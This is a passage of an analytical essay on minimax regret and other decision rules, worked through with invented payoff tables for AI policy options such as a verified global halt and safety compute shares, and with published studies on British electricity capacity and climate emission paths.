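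Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Around a million advanced chips may have no traceable owner. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may see more. MIRI's draft supplements satellites with whistleblowers, power records and surprise inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents and checks for hidden rooms during construction. It is unknown whether all these measures would find a determined state's hidden chips, so they would be a weak basis for entering the halt in a table at its full 95 points.

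Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheats from the first day, it catches up in 12 months. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years catches up in only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause.

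In Gan's example these limits meet after 18.9 months, and self-interest can no longer sustain the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures aren't forecasts, and capping chip production would delay the breakdown. Still, both periods are far shorter than the decades MIRI thinks a halt might need. Even when monitoring is just strong enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. That isn't the probability that the halt fails, because countries in the model comply when cheating isn't in their interest.

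Governments held talks about AI in 2026 but did not negotiate a halt. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

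An incident channel and shared testing could become parts of an Off Switch, but they don't yet give any government the option of a lasting global halt. A government can try for one, and an analyst then has to decide what payoff to assign to the attempt.

### Two ways to enter a doubtful halt

One repair is to give the attempt the payoffs it would have if it failed, as it probably would. Suppose a rival cheats in secret and the halt collapses. The government has then given up as much as if the halt had held, so it still gets 10 if transformative AI never comes and 0 in the doom scenario. If safety work decides the outcome, it gets only 15, because the rival has pulled ahead. (These payoffs are also invented.) The attempt is then not the best option in any row, so all the benchmarks return to their values in the base table and Moderate safety again has the smallest maximum regret.

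Calling failure likely is a statement about probability, and entering 15 treats failure as certain. With a chance p that the halt holds, the average payoff in the safety scenario is 15 + 80p. Moderate safety keeps winning until that average passes the earlier threshold of 65, when p exceeds 62.5 per cent. The government therefore only needs to judge whether p is above or below 62.5 per cent, not forecast it precisely. It also has to explain why it will estimate the chance that diplomacy succeeds but not the chance of transformative AI. The 62.5 per cent figure depends on how bad failure is. If a failed halt were worth 40 instead of 15, the figure would be about 45 per cent.

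An analyst can instead make feasibility part of the scenario by splitting the safety scenario in two, one in which an attempted halt would hold and one in which it would fail. This doesn't require estimating the probability of either.

| Regrets | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Attempted halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 0 | 6 | 25 | 40 |
| Safety work decides the outcome, and a halt would hold | 90 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
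| Safety work decides the outcome, and a halt would fail | 55 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| Doom whatever we do | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Maximum regret** | **90** | **55** | **35** | **45** |

Heavy preparation wins, as it did when the halt was certain to work. The 35 points are now genuine regret, since the government could have achieved the halt in that scenario. But minimax regret gives the scenario full weight even if the halt has only a 5 per cent chance of holding. Averaging the payoffs at 5 per cent would have favoured Moderate safety, so the government's strategy depends on which repair the analyst prefers.

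Making feasibility part of the scenario also enlarges the table. Each doubtful option can double the number of scenarios, so three such options could turn the original three into 24. Scenarios are also supposed to be outside the decision-maker's control, but the decision-maker has some influence over whether a halt is feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that work on verification has to start early because some of it can't be sped up with more money. A government that never funds this work because it considers a halt hopeless helps to make a halt infeasible. Anderson and Zachary acknowledge that planning decisions can be self-reinforcing in this way, but their analysis assumes that decisions don't affect the scenarios.

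### What the world loses and what the chooser gets wrong

There is nevertheless a good case for comparing strategies with an outcome no government can achieve alone. In Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. When the rival's decision is treated as the scenario, racing has zero regret because it is the better choice whatever the rival does, so it is the minimax-regret choice for both. Each country then gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have got from a joint pause. Neither country's regret table includes this 1.5 difference, because neither could have obtained it alone. A benchmark that includes the joint pause does count the loss, and Gan uses the same 1.5 as the most that either country would pay for monitoring.

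The reply is that the 1.5 measures how far the world fell short, not an error by the country. Pausing while its rival raced would have given the country only 0.6, so racing was not a mistake.

An analyst can separate the regret in the base table in the same way. Moderate safety's regret in the safety scenario is 55 points when measured against an unattainable halt. The government could have avoided 20 of those points by choosing Heavy preparation, but it could not have avoided the other 35, which are the same for every strategy. The analyst can keep those 35 points from changing the verdict by ranking the strategies on avoidable regret alone, and can report them separately as a reason to spend money on making a halt possible.

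Even as a measure of the world's loss, the figure depends on the comparison. In Gan's simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. Coordination accounts for only two of those 53 percentage points, because the probability is 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for the same period. Coordination matters more for longer pauses, because a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A joint pause of 24 months reduces the probability to 7 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If each programme remains dangerous until it finishes, the probability is 79 per cent.

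## How a few scenarios decide the result in electricity, climate and AI studies

The base table has only three scenarios, so it isn't surprising that removing one can change the choice. Published studies use many more, sometimes a hundred, but this often gives little protection against such dependence. A scenario affects the choice only if some option reaches its maximum regret in it, which is why doom has no influence in the base table. The number of scenarios that affect the choice depends on the kind of decision.

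### Decisions about amounts

Some decisions are about amounts, such as how much generating capacity to buy or how to divide a budget. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision has n continuous variables, at most n + 1 scenarios settle the answer, however many the analyst has modelled. Write S for the scenario set and x*(K) for the decision with the smallest maximum regret over a subset K of it. Then

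there is a subset K of S, with at most n + 1 scenarios, for which x*(K) = x*(S).

The theorem has three conditions. The available decisions must form a convex set, which means the planner can choose any compromise between two of them. Regret in each scenario must be quasiconvex, which means the decisions that keep regret below any given level also form a convex set. Every subset of scenarios must have a single best decision. The theorem holds for costs as well as regrets, so it also covers maximin.

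The proof starts from the best decision, where several scenarios usually tie for the largest regret. No small change can reduce the regret in all of them, because then a better decision would exist. A single variable can only go up or down, so two scenarios are enough to block both moves. With two variables there are infinitely many directions, but three scenarios can block them all, much as three pegs can hold a disc in place. Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, extends this to n + 1 scenarios for n variables.

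The budget is split between Moderate safety and Heavy preparation, with a share h going to Heavy preparation. If Full speed is still an option, the regret is 6 + 19h if transformative AI never comes, 20 − 20h if safety work decides the outcome, and 1 + 2h in the doom scenario. The maximum regret is lowest where the first two are equal, at h = 14/39, the earlier share of 36 per cent.

| Scenario removed | Share for Heavy preparation | Maximum regret |
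|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12.8 |
| No transformative AI this century | 86% | 2.7 |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 0% | 6 |
| Doom whatever we do | 36% | 12.8 |

Two of the three scenarios determine the split, as the theorem predicts for one variable, so errors in those two matter much more than errors in the third. If the government has overestimated Heavy preparation's payoff in the no-AI scenario by 10 points, correcting the mistake reduces Heavy preparation's share from 36 to 29 per cent. The same correction in the doom scenario leaves the share unchanged.

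The limit on how many scenarios can decide the result depends on the number of free variables, so adding scenarios doesn't raise it. Dividing a budget among ten programmes leaves nine free variables, because the tenth share is whatever remains. If the conditions hold, at most ten scenarios decide the division, even if analysts have modelled a thousand. The other 990 have no effect on the final shares, but modelling them isn't wasted effort, because nobody can tell which ten matter before doing the calculation.

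### Yes-or-no projects

The theorem fails when the planner must accept or reject whole projects, because half a project isn't available as a compromise. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs and savings are additive, and five scenarios, A to E. Dropping any one of the five scenarios changes the choice, although the theorem's limit of n + 1 would be four.

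| Scenario removed | Projects chosen | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 |
| A | X and Y | 6 |
| B | X, Y and Z | 6 |
| C | X and Z | 8 |
| D | Y | 4 |
| E | Z | 8 |

With all five scenarios in the table, minimax regret rejects every project. Scenario A alone rules out funding X and Y together, which has a regret of 10 there and at most 6 in any other scenario. Scenario B alone rules out funding all three projects, which also has a regret of 10 there. Each of the five scenarios is the only reason that at least one set of projects does not beat doing nothing.

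If a finite menu has a clear winner, the number of scenarios needed to decide the result is still at most the number of rejected options. Each rejected option needs only one scenario in which its regret exceeds the winner's maximum regret. Three projects make eight possible sets, so the limit is seven scenarios. Ten projects make 1,024 sets, so the limit is 1,023. In the base table the limit is two. The safety scenario rules out Full speed, and the no-AI scenario rules out Heavy preparation.

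Depending on more scenarios doesn't necessarily make a choice more stable. In the example of the three projects, an analyst who overlooked any one of the five futures would have recommended spending money that should be kept according to the full table. National Grid, the company that ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret for decisions of this kind in its annual review of which network reinforcements to start.

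### Testing a result by dropping scenarios

An analyst can find out which scenarios matter in a larger study by leaving out each one in turn, as with the base table. This takes little work because each scenario has its own benchmark. Dropping one scenario leaves the regrets in the others unchanged, so the analyst only has to find each option's new maximum regret.

It helps to record both whether dropping each scenario changes the choice and how far it lowers the maximum regret, because the regret may fall greatly while the choice stays the same.

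Dropping one scenario at a time can miss that the result depends on a group of similar scenarios. If two scenarios both rule out Full speed, removing only one changes nothing, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The analyst therefore has to drop all the scenarios that share a doubtful assumption at once.

The test is also limited to futures that somebody has already included. A new scenario can overturn the choice only if the winner's regret there is greater than the runner-up's current maximum. In the base table the runner-up, Heavy preparation, has a maximum regret of 25, so a critic would have to describe a future in which Moderate safety falls more than 25 points short of the best option. Decisions about amounts have no such margin. The 36 per cent split has a maximum regret of 12.8, and a new scenario in which its regret is even slightly higher will shift the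 split a little.

### Electricity capacity in Britain

National Grid's annual capacity report recommended how much generating capacity to secure at auction for a future winter. The 2015 report, which concerned the winter of 2019–20, used 19 scenarios. Five were core scenarios, with different assumptions about how the electricity system and demand would develop. The other 14 were "sensitivities", such as a change in the severity of the winter or in the output of renewables. The decision had one variable, the capacity x in megawatts, and the cost in each scenario was

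£17,000 × E(x) + £49,000 × x,

where E(x) is the number of megawatt-hours of demand that the system would be expected to leave unmet over the winter. An extra megawatt was therefore worth buying only if it prevented at least 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand.

In National Grid's analysis, minimax regret gave a recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary repeated the calculation with only the two most extreme scenarios, both of which were sensitivities, and got the same result. The five core scenarios around which National Grid had built the analysis had no effect on the recommendation, and neither did the other 12 sensitivities.

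The shape of the costs explains why the extremes decide. Unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity grows, at some rate λ, and the scenarios differ mainly in how much capacity they call for. Let d be the capacity bought minus the capacity that would have been best in a given scenario. Regret is then proportional to

e^(−λd) − 1 + λd.

Regret rises steeply when the planner buys too little capacity and more gently when the planner buys too much. Every scenario has the same curve, shifted left or right, and the recommended capacity is where the two outermost curves cross. All the curves in between are lower at that point, so they don't affect the recommendation. Anderson and Zachary prove a general version for capacity planning, in which the analyst can delete a scenario without changing the answer if its demand is a weighted average of the demands in other scenarios.

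The formula also gives the influence of each extreme scenario. If the highest capacity requirement in any scenario rose by 1 GW, the recommendation would rise by between 0.5 and 1 GW. The same increase in the lowest requirement would raise it by less than 0.5 GW. A 1 GW change in any scenario between them would not affect the recommendation unless it made that scenario the new extreme. The analyst's choice of how cold to make the study's coldest winter therefore determines much of the result.

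Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to National Grid, which examined the sensitivities thoroughly in its 2017 report. That year's recommendation did not change. But the concern persisted, and in 2021 the government-appointed panel of technical experts that reviews the reports worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. National Grid was still using minimax regret when Anderson and Zachary wrote in 2022.

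As a remedy, Anderson and Zachary propose grouping each core scenario with its own extreme versions and requiring that an extreme is never more likely than its core. The planner then looks for the worst average regret that this requirement allows. If a decision has a regret of 4 in a core scenario and 20 in its one extreme version, ordinary minimax regret would count 20. Under the requirement, the extreme can have at most half the weight, so the group counts as 12. At most n + 1 groups decide the result, but several scenarios within each group can contribute to it. But the method requires somebody to judge which scenarios are less likely than others.

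### A hundred climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger scenario set. It examines integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. These models give different results, and there are no agreed probabilities for which is right.

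The researchers built 100 models by combining five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions, which convert warming into economic losses. For each model they found the best path of emissions cuts. They then ran all 100 paths through all 100 models and calculated 10,000 regrets. Each model supplied both a scenario and an option, and they measured regret in each scenario against the path designed for it.

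The study still uses probabilities. Each model contains uncertain quantities, such as how strongly temperature responds to emissions, and Rennels and colleagues average over these before they calculate regret. They use minimax regret only for the choice between models.

The winning path eliminates net emissions by 2050 and soon afterwards removes more carbon dioxide than the world emits. About 80 per cent of the paths considered do not reach net zero until after 2050, and 30 per cent not until after 2100. Averaged across the 100 models, warming under the winning path peaks at 2.2°C, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of path and model, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

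Minimax regret favors the fast path because cutting emissions too little can lead to far more regret than cutting them too much. A path that emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than would have been best has about four times the average regret of one that emits 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times the largest regret.

Most of this asymmetry comes from one damage function, which Burke, Hsiang and Miguel published in 2015. In this function, warming changes the rate of economic growth, so the losses persist and accumulate, whereas in the other four a hot year reduces only that year's output. Scenarios that use it account for most of the highest regrets. The projections of population, income and emissions also matter. Economists usually take these from the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) lists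 them as running from "Sustainability" to "Fossil-fueled Development". A path designed for the sustainable future cuts emissions slowly, because that future has fewer emissions to cut, so its regret is high if the world develops differently. The minimax regret path guards against high emissions and high damages occurring together.

Neither part of the models is settled. Cai describes extensive debate over damage functions, including Martin Weitzman's proposal for one in which 6°C of warming destroys half of all output. The growth-based function is also hard to extend to 2300, the end of the study, because it eventually makes cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer than they would have been without warming. Rennels and colleagues therefore cap a country's gain at 500 per cent of its baseline income and its loss at 100 per cent, whereas some earlier studies capped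 gains at 100 per cent. Such a cap would have limited influence on an average over 100 models, but under minimax regret it helps set the payoffs in the scenarios that decide the result.

By contrast, the study varies the cost of cutting emissions very little. Both cost versions come from the same 2016 model and differ only in whether large-scale carbon dioxide removal becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to a shortage of suitable cost functions. No scenario combines ordinary damages with radically different costs for rapid cuts. Adding one in which those cuts were ruinously expensive might give the winning path a much larger regret. The base table would be one-sided in the same way if it left out the scenario in which transformative AI never comes.

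Rennels and colleagues test their result with a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, and with average regret in place of maximum regret. They report no test that drops scenarios. Leaving out one model at a time would reveal little, because 20 of the 100 models share the growth-based damage function and removing one leaves 19 similar ones. A useful test would drop all 20 as scenarios but keep the paths designed for them as options. Dropping those paths too would change both the scenarios and the options, and nobody could tell which change had altered the result. The test could be run using only the 10,000 regrets already calculated.

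In the study, the path based on equal weighting of the models reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after the minimax regret path. Rennels and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging over models may lead to higher emissions than regret-based rules do. Equal weighting also has defects, because its weights depend on how the analyst lists the models.

But Rennels and colleagues chose the minimax regret path from the 100 candidates and designed the equal-weight path separately, without restricting it to those candidates. Their test with average regret is a fairer comparison, because minimizing average regret over a fixed set of options amounts to weighting the scenarios equally. The path this test selected from the 100 candidates also reached zero emissions in 2050, but it cut emissions slightly more slowly before then and went below zero several decades later.

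The gap of nearly thirty years may therefore come from the set of 100 candidate paths rather than from the decision rule. Testing this would require a search for the minimax regret path that isn't limited to those candidates. The asymmetry between cutting too little and cutting too much doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is still the better argument for rapid cuts.

### Compute shares for AI safety

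Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to AI safety. This working paper, a companion to the one on international agreements, concerns a single AI company that divides its computing power between research on more capable models (initially 50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and serving customers (45 per cent). With that split, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control along the way.

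These figures come from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Gan's own assumptions. Gan describes the results as conditional on that scenario and also reports cases with a lower starting risk.

A regulator wants to reduce the risk by changing the shares, but must stay within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator has to set the shares before learning how safety research works.

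Gan represents that uncertainty with 13 scenarios, which the paper calls technologies. One is the baseline. Nine change a single feature:

- safety research is a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive, or its productivity rises threefold as models improve;
- safety knowledge loses half its value by the time the most capable model arrives;
- the output of safety research grows with the company's total computing power;
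- safety work also advances capability, with each unit of safety computing worth a fifth of a unit of capability research;
- some or all of the danger continues after the 18 months.

The last three combine several of these changes. The menu contains 11,804 ways to divide the computing power, in steps of half a percentage point. A division's regret is its probability of catastrophe minus that of the best division on the same menu, which a regulator who knew the technology would choose.

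Finishing the most capable model frees computing power from capability research. The results depend on whether all of it or none of it can immediately be used to serve customers.

| Can the freed computing power serve customers? | Service customers may lose | Capability research | Safety research | Worst regret, all 13 technologies | Worst regret, the 10 where safety work doesn't advance capability |
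|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 34.5% | 49.5% | 30.5% | 6.52 | 0.28 |
| Yes | 69.1% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 7.78 | 0.17 |
| No | 11.5% | 41.0% | 14.0% | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| No | 34.5% | 29.5% | 27.0% | 7.37 | 0.10 |
| No | 69.1% | 21.5% | 41.0% | 8.36 | 0.17 |

In the main case, the worst regret comes from the technology in which safety work advances capability and also produces more as total computing power grows. With that technology, the chosen shares leave a 36.2 per cent risk, which a regulator who knew the technology could have reduced to 30.3 per cent. When safety work speeds up capability research, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less service, so the informed regulator can give safety research a larger share. A regulator who doesn't know the technology can't count on this, because he or she must choose shares that keep both promises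 in all 13 technologies.

The last column keeps the shares fixed and gives their regrets in ten of the technologies. If the regulator chose again after dropping the other three, it would choose the same shares in the first row, to within rounding, because they already have zero regret in all ten and regret can't be negative. Dropping the three technologies also wouldn't allow more safety research, since the service limit is tighter when safety work doesn't advance capability. The reported worst regret would still fall from 5.90 points to zero. In the fourth row, the shares might change slightly, but the worst regret among the ten could fall by at most a further 0.15 points.

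So Gan can reasonably conclude that uncertainty about the productivity of safety research hardly matters to this choice. Changing other model parameters weakens the finding only slightly. In 12 such variants, the worst regret among the ten technologies is at most 1.13 points. However, the 13 technologies do not cover the assumptions that most affect who gives up computing power. In the main case, the share for capability research is 50 or 41 per cent, depending on whether the freed computing power can serve customers. Gan treats these two possibilities as separate studies, each with its own answer, but a regulator who doesn't know which is true would need both in one table.

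The assumed value of extra service to customers is also the same for every technology. In the baseline, this value rises with the square root of the service. If it levels off much faster, as the fourth root, capability research falls to 37.9 per cent in the best fixed shares for the baseline technology, even when all the freed computing power can serve customers. If it levels off more slowly, with an exponent of three quarters, capability research stays at 50 per cent even when none of the freed computing power can serve customers.

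The result also depends on the starting shares of computing power. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than 64 per cent of computing power, slowing it becomes the smaller sacrifice to make for safety, however much customers can use. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 implies that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of the year went to purposes other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may still be below 64 per cent, but it gives reason to doubt that a table based on a 50 per cent share gives the right answer for Anthropic.

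The menu of options also leaves out some possible improvement, because all 11,804 options keep the shares constant over time. For the baseline technology, Gan finds that doing more safety research early and less later reduces the risk from 57.7 to 51.0 per cent at the same cost to customers. This gain of 6.7 points is larger than the worst regret in the main case, but it doesn't count as regret because regret is measured only against options on the menu.

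A choice with small regret can also be very risky. If the danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the chosen shares in the main case leave a 99.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their regret is zero because no other division that keeps the two promises does better.

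## Scenarios in which every strategy fails

The case in which the chosen computing shares left a 99.25 per cent chance of catastrophe is a *futile scenario*, one in which every option considered does almost equally badly. The benchmark is barely higher than any option's payoff, so all the regrets are close to zero and the scenario has no influence on the choice.

The doom payoffs in the base table could be further apart without changing the choice. Moderate safety's regret under doom is only 1, and doom could overturn the choice only if that regret exceeded 25, Heavy preparation's maximum. The level of the payoffs doesn't matter either, because payoffs of −9,997, −9,998 and −10,000 would produce the same regrets as 3, 2 and 0.

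Under maximin, unlike minimax regret, a futile scenario can determine the choice. In the base table, removing doom raises the worst payoffs from 3, 2 and 0 to 5, 40 and 25, so maximin switches from Full speed to Moderate safety. Minimax regret picks Moderate safety with or without doom.

Anderson and Zachary relate maximin to extreme risk aversion. Their decision-maker maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−kz), where z is the payoff and a higher k means more aversion to risk. As k grows, the worst scenario dominates the calculation, however small its probability. If doom has a probability of 1 per cent and the other two scenarios are equally likely, full speed scores highest once k exceeds about 1.4. At that level of risk aversion, which hardly any government would claim to have, a fall from 3 points to 2 is about three times as bad as a fall from 60 to 3.

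Futile scenarios also occur in ordinary business. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe a firm that must set a whole-number price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's. The product costs 1 to make, and the only customer will pay up to 4. If the rival charges 0 or 1, the firm can't make a profit at any price. Maximin ranks prices 1 to 4 equally, because each earns nothing in the worst case, but minimax regret picks 3. If we exclude the scenarios where the rival charges 0 or 1, maximin picks 2 and minimax regret still picks 3.

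### Whether the axioms allow it

A supporter of maximin might try to avoid the problem by ignoring the doom scenario. Puppe and Schlag show when this is consistent with the conditions that Milnor used to characterise maximin. In their example, the first option yields 0 in a bad scenario and 20 in a good one, while the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second option because its worst outcome is one point better. Now suppose that no possible option could yield more than 1 in the bad scenario or less than 10 in the good one. A rule that applies maximin only to the good scenarios, whenever there are any, would then pick the first option and still satisfy all of Milnor's conditions.

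The symmetry condition explains this. Under it, relabelling the scenarios changes nothing, so an option that yields 10 in one scenario and 25 in the other is exactly as good as one that yields 25 and 10. This is the only condition that compares payoffs in different scenarios, and it applies only if both payoffs are possible in both. If doom can never yield more than 3 and the other scenarios never less than 5, the condition cannot be used to compare payoffs in doom with payoffs in the others.

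The axioms permit ignoring doom in that case but don't require it, since ordinary maximin also satisfies them. Maximin is again the only acceptable rule if the ranges overlap, meaning that the best possible payoff in any scenario is strictly better than the worst possible payoff in any other. For this result, Puppe and Schlag also assume that the ranking doesn't change when every option is mixed, in the same proportion, with a payoff that is the same in all scenarios.

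Minimax regret isn't immune, even though it uses only payoff differences within each scenario. Puppe and Schlag find that if the scenarios' payoff ranges don't overlap, its axioms permit ignoring either the bad scenarios or the good ones. Someone could consider only the doom scenario and choose Full speed, which has zero regret there, without violating any axiom. Unless the scenarios have some payoffs in common, the axioms can't establish that a point lost in the doom scenario is worth the same as a point lost elsewhere. An analyst who lets doom drop out of a regret table has already judged those points equal by choosing the scale.

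### When doom is not futile

The payoffs 3, 2 and 0 are close together because the world ends badly under all three strategies, but the years before the end may still differ. Suppose Heavy preparation would delay doom by several decades, and the payoffs in that scenario are 3 for Full speed, 10 for Moderate safety and 40 for Heavy preparation (also invented). The regrets become 37, 30 and 0. The maximum regrets across the table are then 55, 30 and 25, so minimax regret selects Heavy preparation.

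Whether 40 is reasonable depends on what the payoffs measure. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival would enter almost the same payoff for every strategy, so doom would be futile. Someone who also counts the lives of people alive today would place a high value on decades of delay. A delay of a year or two probably wouldn't change the verdict on either view, because Moderate safety loses only if it falls more than 25 points behind.

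Doom may also look inevitable because the analyst has left out the option that would avert it. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the institute's belief that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent misaligned, smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. If an analyst agrees but lists only weaker measures, every option will fail in that scenario, and it will drop out of the calculation even though it is MIRI's main reason to act.

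In this variant, the Verified halt scores 60 in the doom scenario instead of 0. Its other payoffs stay at 10 in the scenario without transformative AI and 95 in the scenario where safety work decides the outcome.

| Regrets | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom unless there is a halt | 57 | 58 | 60 | 0 |
| **Maximum regret, all scenarios** | **90** | **58** | **60** | **40** |

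Minimax regret now picks the halt, which it rejected when the halt did nothing to prevent doom. It would do so for any halt payoff above 40 in the doom scenario. That scenario now affects the choice, because without it the rule would pick Heavy preparation. Payoffs in the doom scenario can also now reach 60, which overlaps with payoffs in the other scenarios, so it no longer meets Puppe and Schlag's condition for being ignored.

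If the government can't bring about a halt but the analyst still measures regret against one, Moderate safety wins among the three remaining strategies, with a maximum regret of 58 against 60 for Heavy preparation. That margin is the difference between their doom payoffs of 2 and 0. The choice then depends on a tiny difference in a scenario where every available strategy fails, which is the same fault that supporters of minimax regret find in maximin. For a government that can't bring about a halt, doom is futile and the analyst should leave it out.

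Pessimism about effort can make a scenario look hopeless too. Suppose an analyst believes that nobody will ever take safety work seriously, and so enters 3, 2 and 0 in the safety scenario as well. Full speed then has zero regret in every scenario and wins. But Heavy preparation's payoff should describe what happens if the government carries it out. The government is deciding how much effort to make, so the scenario should not include a forecast that it won't try.

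The pessimism may instead be about whether the work would succeed if somebody did it. If the chance of success is q, and failure means the doom payoffs, the average payoffs in the safety scenario are 3 + 2q for Full speed, 2 + 38q for Moderate safety and 60q for Heavy preparation. Moderate safety replaces Full speed as the minimax regret choice once q passes about 16 per cent. An analyst who treats a 20 per cent chance as hopeless therefore changes the government's strategy without the probability appearing in the table.

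One argument against rounding down comes from *Success without dignity*, an essay on how the world might avoid catastrophe. It suggests that making AI systems of roughly human ability do what their developers intend could be easy and inexpensive. Such systems could then greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. Somebody would still have to stop the misaligned systems and keep AI aligned as it went beyond human level, and the essay allows that the problem may be "fiendishly hard". The essay attaches no probability to this path, so it can't show that q exceeds 16 per cent, but it does give the analyst a reason to estimate q before dismissing the scenario.

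Whether a scenario is hopeless depends on which strategies the analyst considers. Three strategies can all fail in a scenario where a fourth would succeed, so calling a scenario hopeless means little until the analyst says which options they have tried in it and what they count as a payoff.

### Planning for worlds that can be saved

Some AI safety writers who think catastrophe is likely argue for concentrating on the scenarios where action matters. Jeffrey Ladish's essay *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had written that humanity was very probably doomed and should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A good player works out which cards could still bring a win, known as outs, and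 plans for one of them to turn up, however unlikely. *Different senses of alignment by default* uses the term "affectable worlds" for scenarios in which choices most affect the outcome. Aggressive regulation is unnecessary if market forces will make AI safe anyway, and modest measures will fail if safety requires heroic effort.

A short calculation supports this view. Let P be the probability of survival, and suppose each unit of safety work adds a fixed amount to the log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The gain in P is then proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and 0.0099 when P is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work therefore raises P about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 or 99 per cent.

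But Yudkowsky's stated goal, which Ladish accepts for the sake of argument, is to maximise the log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent counts for as much as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. An analyst who used log odds as payoffs would find far fewer futile scenarios, because small differences between tiny chances of survival would produce large regrets.

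A loss that is the same for every option doesn't change the expected-value ranking either. If doom has probability p and every strategy scores −100 there, each average includes the same −100p, and the ranking depends only on the other scenarios. Unlike minimax regret, expected value still reflects small differences between the doom payoffs, which matter more as doom becomes more likely. If those payoffs are the base table's 3, 2 and 0, and the other two scenarios are equally likely, Full speed has the highest expected value once the probability of doom exceeds about 94 per cent.

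One objection to planning only for winnable worlds is that people may forget how unlikely those worlds are. Ladish suspects that Yudkowsky prefers the bleaker slogan to guard against this in people who need to believe there is a reasonable way out. He concedes that his own framing could encourage planners to rely on "comfortable improbabilities". But he replies that a player has to find a real out before playing to it, and shouldn't assume that some clever scheme will work. He thinks any viable plan probably needs several things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. This is sound advice about where to work, but it becomes dangerous if the planner makes other decisions as though the rest were settled, because five independent requirements with even chances all hold only about 3 per cent of the time.

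A planner who has ruled out most scenarios may also accept reckless gambles. Suppose a drastic emergency measure has invented payoffs of 10 if transformative AI never comes, 5 if safety work decides the outcome and 30 in the doom scenario. If the planner is certain of doom and lists only that scenario, the gamble has zero regret and the original strategies have regrets of 27 to 30. In the full table, the gamble's maximum regret is 55 and Moderate safety has the lowest, at 28. The planner has left out the scenarios where the gamble does its damage, which are those that might have turned out well.

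Ladish replies that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that playing to one's outs doesn't justify carrying out bad ones. Whether that holds depends on the plans people actually propose, and the regret calculation doesn't guarantee it. If the gamble scored 60 in the doom scenario, its maximum regret of 55 would be the lowest of any option, and minimax regret would choose it no matter how unlikely doom was. Expected value would choose it over Moderate safety only if the probability of doom exceeded about 37 per cent, with the other two scenarios again equally likely.

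Even when the probability of doom doesn't affect the choice among existing strategies, it affects how hard to look for new ones. Ladish says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of one's time searching for them. An emergency option used only in the doom scenario, where it raised Moderate safety's payoff from 2 to 60, would be worth about 1 point on average if the probability of doom were 2 per cent and about 52 points if it were 90 per cent. Minimax regret recommends Moderate safety to both governments, but the one facing a 90 per cent probability should be willing to spend far more on finding such an option.

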